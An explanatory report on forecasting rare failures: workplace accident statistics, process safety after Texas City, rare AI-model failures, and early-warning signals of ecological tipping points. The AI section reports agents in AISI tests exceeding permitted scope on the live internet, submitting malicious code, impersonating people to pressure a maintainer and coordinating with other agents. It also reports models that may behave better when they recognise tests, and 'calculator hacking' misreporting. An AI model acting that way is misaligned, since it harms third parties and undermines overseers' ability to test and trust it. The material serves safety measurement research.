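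Bellamy later found that the ratio of deaths to lesser injuries also varied between hazards, and that small accidents can help people prevent large ones of the same type. The Dutch ratio may have changed over time. The Netherlands Labour Authority's *2023 workplace accidents monitor* (2024) counted 69 deaths among 2,386 victims, or 2.9%, a smaller share than in any year from 1998 to 2009. Safer work, better medical care or a change in which accidents companies report could explain this.

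Studies disagree on whether small and large accidents have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite one that found distinct causes and another, of British railways, that found consistent ones. Both could be right if the answer depends on which hazards dominate.

### How many hours an injury rate needs

A single company's injury rate is often too uncertain to show whether its safety has changed. The usual American measure, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. A company with 500 employees and five such injuries in a year has a rate of 1.0. The 95% interval for its underlying rate runs from about 0.3 to 2.3, so the measured rate could easily double the next year by chance alone.

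Matthew Hallowell, an engineer at the University of Colorado, and his colleagues worked out how much data a company would need in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020). To report a rate of 1.0 reliably to one decimal place, the margin of error must be no more than 0.05 either way. If *n* is the number of injuries, that requires

1.96 / √*n* = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 1,540 injuries

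At one injury per 200,000 hours, measuring the rate to one decimal place takes about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work for roughly 150,000 people. A second decimal place would take about 30 billion hours. Many companies nevertheless report the rate to two decimal places and use those figures to choose contractors.

Hallowell and his colleagues also found no association between this rate and deaths. This conflicts with the mining study less than it seems to, because the rate varies so much at random that it would hide a weak link. Yorio and Moore needed thousands of mines to find one, and their adjusted results for ordinary injuries were also close to zero.

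### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit that makes a component of petrol had overfilled a distillation tower. An instrument showed about 8 feet of liquid, and falling, when the tower held about 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into a drum and erupted from its stack, which opened straight into the air. The vapour caught fire, probably when it reached an idling truck. The dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit. Some had just come back from a lunch celebrating a month without a lost-time injury.

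The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that BP had relied on the refinery's low injury rate as a sign of safety, even though three workers had died there in 2004. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had made the same mistake across its five American refineries, treating improving injury rates as evidence of good *process safety*, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases involving dangerous materials.

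Most workplace injuries come from causes such as falls and badly handled tools. Handrails and gloves prevent many of them but can't stop a tower from overflowing. But Texas City had also had many small events that shared a cause with the explosion. The board found that the liquid had risen too high in most of the unit's earlier start-ups, and that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994. BP did not investigate these events properly. They had ended without disaster, which people often find reassuring, as the designers of the Beznau plant did in 1974.

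The board and the panel were investigating after a disaster, so we can't use their findings to estimate how often refineries with low injury rates have explosions. The findings do show that a refinery with a low injury rate can have an explosion, and they suggest that BP would have had a better warning if it had counted high liquid levels and vapour releases.

### The four tiers of API 754

The board recommended that the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, jointly write a standard for measuring process safety. The union withdrew in 2009, and the API published *Recommended Practice 754* the following year. It keeps the pyramid shape but leaves out injuries unrelated to the industrial process.

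| Tier | What the company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | 600 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | 60 kg escapes outdoors within an hour |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | The liquid in a tower rises above its safe limit |
| 4 | Lapses in operation and management | Technicians miss the date for testing a high-level alarm |

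An outdoor release of flammable gas counts as Tier 1 if it reaches 500 kg in an hour and as Tier 2 if it reaches 50 kg. A smaller release also counts as Tier 1 if it kills a worker or injures one badly enough to miss work. The indicators range from Tier 1, the most lagging, to Tier 4, the most leading. Companies can publish their Tier 1 and Tier 2 figures and compare themselves with others because everyone uses the same definitions. Each site chooses its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators and uses them internally.

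This arrangement makes it hard to test how well the lower tiers predict the upper ones. A refinery can choose the alarms and limits that matter most for its own equipment, but researchers can't easily combine its figures with those of other refineries, and little evidence is public. The main argument for the tiers is that a missed alarm test, a high liquid level and a release are steps on the same causal path, while a cut finger is not on that path.

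The mining data offer some indirect support. Events such as roof falls and fires are more like Tier 3 events than ordinary injuries, and they still predicted deaths after the adjustment, while ordinary injuries did not. But each one raised the odds of a death by only 2%, and the difference between underground and surface mines might explain that increase.

Tier 1 events are also too rare for a single site to learn much from a good year. A site that averages two a year has a 14% chance of a year with none. If it halves its true rate, the chance rises to 37%. A year without a Tier 1 event is less than three times as likely at the improved site, so it is only modest evidence of improvement. Tier 3 and 4 counts are larger and show changes sooner, provided that the site tracks indicators of its real dangers. A refinery that tracks high liquid levels, for example, may learn nothing about corrosion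 in its pipes.

### Precursors of serious injuries

Companies have made a similar change in how they try to prevent deaths from falls, vehicles and electricity. They look for precursors of serious injuries and fatalities rather than giving every injury the same weight. A precursor is a high-risk situation in which safeguards are missing, ineffective or ignored, and which is likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it continues. The consultancy BST, which studied seven large companies, estimated in 2011 that only about a fifth of recordable injuries could have been serious or fatal. The rest may be worth preventing for their own sake, but they are probably poor indicators of the risk of a death.

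An accident's outcome can be a poor guide to how severe it could have been. In the mines, handling material caused 46% of permanently disabling injuries but very few deaths. But a dropped hammer that hits nobody may be a serious precursor. A 2 kg hammer lands with about 20 joules of energy after falling one metre and about 590 after falling 30 metres, which is enough to kill someone. Although Manuele objects to Heinrich, he accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a high-energy source, such as heavy vehicles or electricity.

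Energy is easier to measure than "what might have happened", so the score depends less on the judgement of a supervisor who would prefer a low one. The method still needs testing against deaths, and a company with one death every five years would need decades to record enough. Several companies could pool their records, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a precursor.

### When managers reward low counts

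Injury and near-miss counts become less reliable when bonuses or contracts depend on them. A worker who could lose the whole team its bonus by reporting a cut has a good reason to hide it. A survey of workers at three industrial sites, published by Glenn Pransky and colleagues in 1999, found that fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although about 30% had lost time or had their duties restricted because of one. Workers had several reasons for not reporting, including fear of reprisals, so the study can't isolate the effect of rewards.

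Companies with the most injuries may also report the smallest share of them. In 2008 Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the official injury records of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same site. Contractors whose employees thought management took safety seriously had left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, while the others had left out 81%. At those rates, a contractor with 100 injuries would report 19 and a safer one with 50 would report about 27, so a client who chose the contractor with the lower count would pick the more dangerous one.

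Hidden injuries also affect research, because mines can conceal a sprained wrist much more easily than a death. If the most dangerous mines concealed the most injuries, the link between injuries and deaths would look weaker in Yorio and Moore's data than it really is.

Some managers reward near-miss reports to encourage openness. But if every worker must file two a month, many will report trivial hazards such as untied shoelaces. A rising count could then mean more danger, more honesty or just more trivial reports. Automatic records help with some process hazards, since a refinery's control system can log every time the liquid in a tower passes its limit, without relying on operators to report it. A manager could still reduce that count by raising the limit, so raising it should require approval from someone whose bonus does not depend on the count.

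## Estimating rare AI failures from frequent ones

Developers can test an AI model on thousands or millions of inputs before release, but users may then send it billions. Some of the worst failures will be too rare to turn up in testing, so developers have to estimate their frequency without having seen one.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a model fails on each query with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes a clean record only 5% likely:

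(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a million user queries a day would produce 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request when it gets a particular kind of prompt, which makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred.

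The bound also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, and they often don't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests, and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in real use could be well above 3/*n*.

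### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the worst run, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and posed as several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

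Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. But this average combines models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | below about 7% (3/*n*) |

The interval also assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The 122 runs therefore contain less information than 122 independent trials would, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

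Neither the rate nor the interval applies to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the permitted scope to solve the challenge. The interval covers only the chance variation between runs under these conditions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

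The failure rate can depend heavily on the test setting. Anthropic's review of its own cyber tests found three incidents in 141,006 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one in 47,000, nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But Anthropic had intended to keep those test environments offline, so in most runs the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. A more useful rate would include only the runs in which the failure was possible.

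### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

Simple counting treats all harmless answers alike, but a model that refuses a request once might comply one time in a thousand or one time in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this difference to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, they can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to that sentence, which takes much less computation.

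Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). If *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

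log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they extend the line to where *S* = 1/*n*.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test queries. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of *p* by the same factor, which is one half in this example.

| Query | Elicitation probability | Source |
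|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

The worst query in this test would fail about once in 10,000 attempts, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about once in 10.

The researchers also use the line to estimate the share of queries that will exceed a chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one failure across all queries. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

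### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, two of them without safety training, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores (the log-normal method). The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

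| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 230 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one target answer | 19 | 330 |

An error of a factor of 47 is less alarming when the probability is tiny. The typical error in the highest probability fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. A forecast that is too low could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal ones.

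These figures mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in them. The typical error in forecasts of the highest probability fell to a factor of about 1.5. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but a query in the larger set did. A developer would most have needed a warning in these cases, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of them.

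The researchers also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. When no test prompt had raised the probability of a bad choice above 50%, the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the log-normal method's 18.

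In these experiments, the larger set was at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but did not check this. They also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt.

### Failures that the test set does not contain

Schwarzer and Niekum examined what happens when the most dangerous kind of query is missing from the test. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

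They found the same bias with real users' prompts. Using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. But when they trained a model without a safeguard against making it riskier, the forecasts improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method has not been tested on models larger than 8 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

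Elicitation probabilities can also take many samples to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests when sampled once per request. When sampled 10,000 times per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

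To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000. Each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous. The risk is probably small for a text answer that stays in the laboratory, but greater for an agent with internet access.

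### When the model or its users change

Extrapolation is easiest to defend for one model, one behaviour and one pattern of use. As with the accident pyramid, it works only if the frequent and rare failures share a cause and the relation between them stays the same.

Retraining can change that relation. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. To predict the new rates, the researchers took the openings of old conversations and had the new model write the next reply. For 8 of those 11 behaviours, this method was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate on average over all 20.

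The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to reduce. But the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so engineers could not have estimated its rate from the failure records of earlier models.

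Rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Users may also adapt their prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no intent to defeat the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it works and then share it with thousands of people, so a prompt that was one in a million during testing may become common.

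### Severe failures that need a further ability

The frequency of small failures is a poor guide to the frequency of a severe failure that requires an additional ability. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its permitted scope in 1% of runs, and 1 in 200 of those runs leads to a serious attack. Serious attacks then occur once in 20,000 runs. The developer trains a new model that exceeds its scope half as often but is much better at deceiving people, so 1 in 20 of those runs leads to a serious attack. Serious attacks now occur once in 4,000 runs, five times as often as before.

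| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exceed the permitted scope | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Breaches that lead to a serious attack | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Runs with a serious attack | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Minor breaches have halved, while serious attacks have become five times as common. To notice this, the developer would have to test the new model's ability to deceive people as well as count its breaches.

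The straight-line forecast can also suggest an ability that the model does not have. A language model assigns some probability to every possible sentence, and the line keeps rising, so the forecast will always predict that any given sentence appears after enough queries. But a model that names one ingredient of a chemical weapon may still be unable to guide someone through making the weapon. If the researchers instead count only complete, working instructions and the model never produces any, they have no scores to fit a line to.

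A developer who knows how many queries a model receives can use a forecast to estimate when a failure the model is already capable of will first occur. If a failure occurs once in 100 million queries and users send 10 million a day, the first will come after about ten days on average. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment to estimate how much longer the risk will stay low. However, their forecasts are expressed in numbers of queries to an existing model, so they can't give a date for a capability that depends on further training or new tools.

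## Why systems recover more slowly before a tipping point

The methods described so far rely on records of failures, or of small events that resemble them. Ecologists also look for an approaching collapse in systems where nothing has gone wrong yet, by measuring how those systems respond to small disturbances.

### A lake with two stable states

A shallow lake can be clear or turbid (murky), and each condition tends to sustain itself. In clear water, light reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants hold the mud in place and take up nutrients that would otherwise feed algae. In turbid water, algae and loose mud block the light, so the plants can't grow back. Ecologists call these conditions *alternative stable states*, because at some nutrient levels the lake can remain in either one.

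Suppose that phosphorus from farms slowly builds up in a lake. The water stays almost as clear as before until the concentration reaches 100 micrograms per litre. Then the plants die and the lake turns turbid. The farmers cut the phosphorus back to 90, where the lake used to be clear, but it stays turbid until the concentration falls below 50. Between 50 and 100, whether the lake is clear or turbid depends on its history, an effect called *hysteresis*. A small cut in phosphorus before the change could therefore prevent the need for a much larger one afterwards.

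The points at 50 and 100 are *fold bifurcations*, thresholds at which a stable state disappears. The water's clarity changes little before either threshold, so it gives little warning. Wissel showed in 1984 that a system's time to return to equilibrium increases predictably near such a threshold, and he proposed using this to estimate where the threshold lies. Ecologists' early-warning signals are based on this effect, called *critical slowing down*. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that it should produce similar warnings in systems as different as lakes, the climate and the brain.

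*Exit time as a measure of ecological resilience* (Arani, Carpenter and colleagues) compares such a system to a marble in a cup. In a deep cup, a nudged marble quickly rolls back to the bottom. As the cup gets shallower, the marble returns more slowly and a smaller nudge can knock it out.

### The mathematics of slow recovery

Near a stable state, a small disturbance *y* follows the equation

d*y* = −λ*y* d*t* + σ d*W*

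The first term pulls the system back towards the stable state at a recovery rate λ. The second adds random shocks, such as storms, whose size depends on σ. Without further shocks, a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its original size after a time 1/λ, called the recovery time.

In each unit of time, the shocks add σ² to the variance of *y*, and recovery removes 2λ times the current variance. The two effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2λ). The lag-1 autocorrelation between readings taken Δ*t* apart is exp(−λΔ*t*), the fraction of a disturbance that remains at the next reading. If σ and Δ*t* are both 1 and λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the recovery time rises from 1 to 10, the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90.

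The simplest equation with a fold explains why λ falls:

d*x*/d*t* = *c* − *x*²

Here *x* is the state of the system and *c* measures how far conditions are from the threshold. When *c* is positive, *x* stops changing at √*c* and at −√*c*. The upper value is stable. The lower one is a boundary, because if *x* drops below it, *x* keeps falling. If a shock moves the system from √*c* to √*c* + *y*, then

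d*x*/d*t* = *c* − (√*c* + *y*)² = −2√*c* *y* − *y*²

For a small disturbance, *y*² is negligible, so λ = 2√*c*. As *c* approaches zero, the stable state and the boundary meet and the recovery rate falls to zero. The table shows what happens if *c* falls steadily from 0.25.

| Share of the way to the fold | *c* | λ | Recovery time and variance, compared with the start | Lag-1 autocorrelation (Δ*t* = 1) |
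|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.71 | 1.4 times | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 0.32 | 3.2 times | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 10 times | 0.90 |

Most of the rise in autocorrelation comes late. Halfway to the fold, it has risen by only 0.12, which may be hard to detect in a short record.

Less simplified models behave similarly. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population at a low harvest rate and at a rate just below the one that causes collapse. At the higher rate, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive readings rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

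### What the theory assumes

These formulas apply only if the system fluctuates around a stable state. A lake that turns green every summer has a yearly cycle, which analysts have to remove from the data before looking for slower recovery. Slow natural swings, such as those in ocean currents, are harder to remove because they can look like slow recovery.

The control variable, phosphorus in the lake's case, must also drift slowly and in one direction. Suppose one unit of time in the table is a day and the whole drift takes 10,000 days, about 27 years. At the 99% point, 100 days remain and the recovery time is 10 days, so the fluctuations can still reflect the slower recovery. If the whole drift takes only 100 days, one day remains at that point, and the lake will pass the fold before the high autocorrelation in the table has time to develop.

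Rising variance and autocorrelation are reliable signs of slower recovery only if the random shocks are small and their pattern stays steady. If storms become more violent, the variance rises even if the lake recovers as quickly as before. Doubling the size of the shocks, σ, quadruples the variance but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, so it helps to measure both. But if warm spells start to last longer, successive shocks will be more alike, and the autocorrelation can rise without any loss of stability.

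Large shocks can tip the system well before it reaches the fold. In the fold equation, the boundary is 2√*c* from the stable state, or 0.1 at the 99% point. With σ = 0.01, the standard deviation there is about 0.02, so the system will probably stay put for a while. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.22, more than twice the distance to the boundary, so the system would almost certainly have tipped already. (The earlier example with σ = 1 describes the equation for *y* alone, which has no boundary.)

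Strong shocks can also make a system jump back and forth between its two states, which ecologists call *flickering*. Flickering can itself be a warning, but it complicates the usual statistics. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) simulated a flickering population for 10,000 steps. Its standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, because by then the population was mostly in the collapsed state.

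The theory also assumes a smooth local bifurcation, at which a stable state weakens gradually until it disappears or becomes unstable. Slower recovery doesn't prove that an abrupt change is coming, since it can also occur before a gradual one. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) therefore argue in *Early warning signals* that researchers must first establish that the system has a fold bifurcation.

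The type of bifurcation also affects any forecast of when the system will tip. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reports that, if the control variable changes steadily, λ² falls in a straight line before a fold, whereas λ itself does so before a *Hopf bifurcation*, at which a steady state gives way to oscillations. Suppose λ has dropped from 1 to 0.71 over 50 years. Extending the line to zero puts the tipping point about 50 years away for a fold and about 120 years away for a Hopf bifurcation. Both forecasts fail if the control variable starts changing faster or reverses.

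Finally, analysts need enough readings, evenly spaced at intervals that suit the system. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the autocorrelation between daily readings rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Between readings 30 days apart, it rises only from practically zero to 0.05, because disturbances fade almost completely before the next reading. Existing records may be unsuitable because, as Dakos and colleagues note, many sampling schemes space out readings to avoid autocorrelation.

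### Looking for the signal in a record

Researchers can sometimes measure the recovery rate directly by giving a system a small push and timing its return. This is impractical for most natural systems, so they usually analyse the system's own fluctuations instead. Dakos and colleagues demonstrated the standard procedure on a simulated population with natural growth and losses to grazing. They slowly raised the grazing rate over 1,000 steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970.

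The analysis covered only the first 970 steps. Someone monitoring a real population wouldn't know where to stop, and a record that included the start of the collapse could show a false warning, because a steep fall also makes successive readings more alike.

The analyst then removes the long-term trend, since even a gradual decline can raise the autocorrelation. Dakos and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the data and subtracted it from the readings. A curve that is too smooth leaves some of the decline in the data, while one that follows the readings too closely removes the fluctuations the analyst wants to study. With some of the most flexible curves, the standard deviation appeared to fall as the collapse approached, when it should have risen.

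Filling gaps in a record can be just as misleading. Suppose each reading in a series is independent of the others, so the true autocorrelation is zero. If an analyst inserts the average of each neighbouring pair between the two readings, the new series has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.67. If gaps are more common towards the end of the record, filling them could create a convincing but false increase in autocorrelation.

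The analyst then computes the autocorrelation and variance within a *sliding window*. Dakos and colleagues used windows of 485 steps, half the length of the record, and moved the window forward one step at a time. A shorter window picks up recent changes sooner but gives less precise estimates. With 50 readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.37, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is about 0.13, which is larger than the increase in autocorrelation during the first half of the approach to the fold. With 1,000 readings, the standard error is about 0.03.

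*Kendall's tau* measures how consistently the results rise. It compares every pair of values and subtracts the share of pairs that fall over time from the share that rise. For the series 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.50, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means that every value is higher than the one before. Tau doesn't measure the size of the increase, so a steady rise from 0.40 to 0.41 gives the same tau as one from 0.40 to 0.90. In the simulated population, tau for the autocorrelation was 0.944, so about 97% of pairs rose.

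Even a high tau can arise by chance because neighbouring windows overlap. In this example they shared 484 of their 485 readings, so the autocorrelation could hardly change from one window to the next and tended to drift up or down in long runs. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that the standard significance test for tau assumes independent values. With enough data, the test will find a significant trend whether or not the system is losing stability.

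Dakos and colleagues instead compared the result with 1,000 simulated series that had similar fluctuations but no approaching transition. The trend in autocorrelation was stronger than in almost all of them (*p* ≤ 0.001). The trend in standard deviation had a *p*-value of 0.073, which misses the usual 5% threshold, even though this population was certain to collapse.

The comparison series have to resemble a stable version of the system. Shuffling the readings into a random order works poorly because it removes even the autocorrelation that a stable system would have. A common alternative keeps the overall pattern of slow and fast fluctuations but randomises their timing. Du Plessis and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can also be unsuitable, especially for records with gaps.

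The autocorrelation in the simulated population rose significantly with every combination of smoothing and window length that Dakos and colleagues tried. Real records often give less consistent results. An analyst who tries 50 combinations and reports only the strongest trend should also try all 50 on each comparison series and keep its strongest trend. Otherwise, the reported trend will look more unusual than it is.

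Simulations of a stable system can show how often a method raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a real transition. Boettiger and Hastings estimate both by fitting two models to a record, one with a constant recovery rate and one moving towards a fold. They simulate 500 new series from each fitted model and measure how much better the fold model fits each series. If the two groups of results overlap heavily, the record is too short or too noisy to distinguish a stable system from one about to tip. This comparison is more informative than a significance test alone, but it depends on one of the two models being roughly right.

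### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Bury and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise time series from systems approaching a transition. Researchers simulate the training data with simple equations for different kinds of bifurcation, so they know which systems will tip. The network learns to tell these from systems that won't, and can use patterns in the fluctuations that variance and autocorrelation don't capture. Du Plessis and colleagues report that such classifiers can detect more transitions with fewer false alarms than the standard statistics, and may give earlier warnings.

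Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of change. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) applied it to systems that change in steps, and *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the climate. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) found that a network trained only on simulations could predict real transitions, including abrupt climate changes and the collapse of animal populations. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) introduced a network to predict where a tipping point will occur, even from unevenly spaced readings.

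The main weakness of these classifiers is that they often raise false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data. Researchers can simulate millions of transitions, but it is harder to represent all the ways a real system can fluctuate without tipping. Du Plessis and colleagues consider a representative set of these non-tipping cases crucial for any warning system that people will act on. They also note that a network sometimes puts the probability of tipping at 100% long before the event. It is unclear what that probability means when people could still change the outcome, for example by reducing the phosphorus in a lake.

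The network's probabilities also depend on how common transitions were in its training data. If half the training series tipped but few real systems are about to tip, the network will overstate the risk, for the same reason that most alarms about rare events are false.

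## Tests of slowing-down signals in lakes and laboratory populations

Simulated populations recover more slowly from disturbances before they collapse because of the equations the programmer chose. To test whether real populations do the same, ecologists have deliberately pushed some towards collapse, in laboratories and in whole lakes.

### Water fleas with less and less food

For *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), Drake and Griffen kept replicate populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a small crustacean. They gave some populations less and less food and kept a control group in constant conditions. According to the University of Georgia's *Study may help predict extinction tipping point for species*, the underfed populations reached their tipping point after about 300 days and the last of them died out on day 416, while the controls survived.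 Crossing the tipping point therefore made extinction almost certain, but some populations lasted nearly four more months.

All four statistical indicators showed signs of the approaching tipping point as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand, and combining them improved the predictions. The healthy control populations did not show these patterns. Comparison with the controls also made it easier to tell a warning from the temporary changes that the underfed group's numbers had gone through before food began to run short.

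The water fleas were a poor test of warnings before an abrupt collapse. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that they probably went through a gentler change called a *transcritical bifurcation*, in which the number of animals that the food can support shrinks smoothly to zero. Someone who just counted the water fleas might therefore have noticed the decline without any special statistics. No separate experiment established where the tipping point was. Drake said his team had shown that slowing down can happen in populations, "that is all", and that the real world is much noisier than the laboratory.

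### Cyanobacteria in bright light

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, studied a population that should collapse abruptly, a culture of cyanobacteria. These bacteria live by photosynthesis, but too much light harms them. In a dense culture the cells shade one another. If the light becomes strong enough to thin the culture, the remaining cells get more light, which thins it further. Above a critical light level, the whole culture collapses.

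The researchers gave the cyanobacteria small disturbances and measured how quickly they recovered. Recovery slowed as the culture approached the critical light level, over a wide range of conditions. The autocorrelation of the culture's natural fluctuations also rose, which supports using fluctuations as a warning signal in populations that researchers cannot deliberately disturb.

Veraart and colleagues did not think the signals could predict when a collapse would happen, because random shocks affect the timing. They suggested using them to rank systems from resilient to fragile. An agency with 50 lakes and enough money to protect five could use such a ranking to choose which five.

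In this experiment, as in the one on water fleas, nobody had located the tipping point directly. The tipping point may also move. *Data from: Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015) describes another experiment on light-stressed cyanobacteria, in which the cells adapted to the bright light, departed from the path the theory predicted and avoided extinction. A warning about such a population could be correct when given and still turn out to be a false alarm if the cells then adapt.
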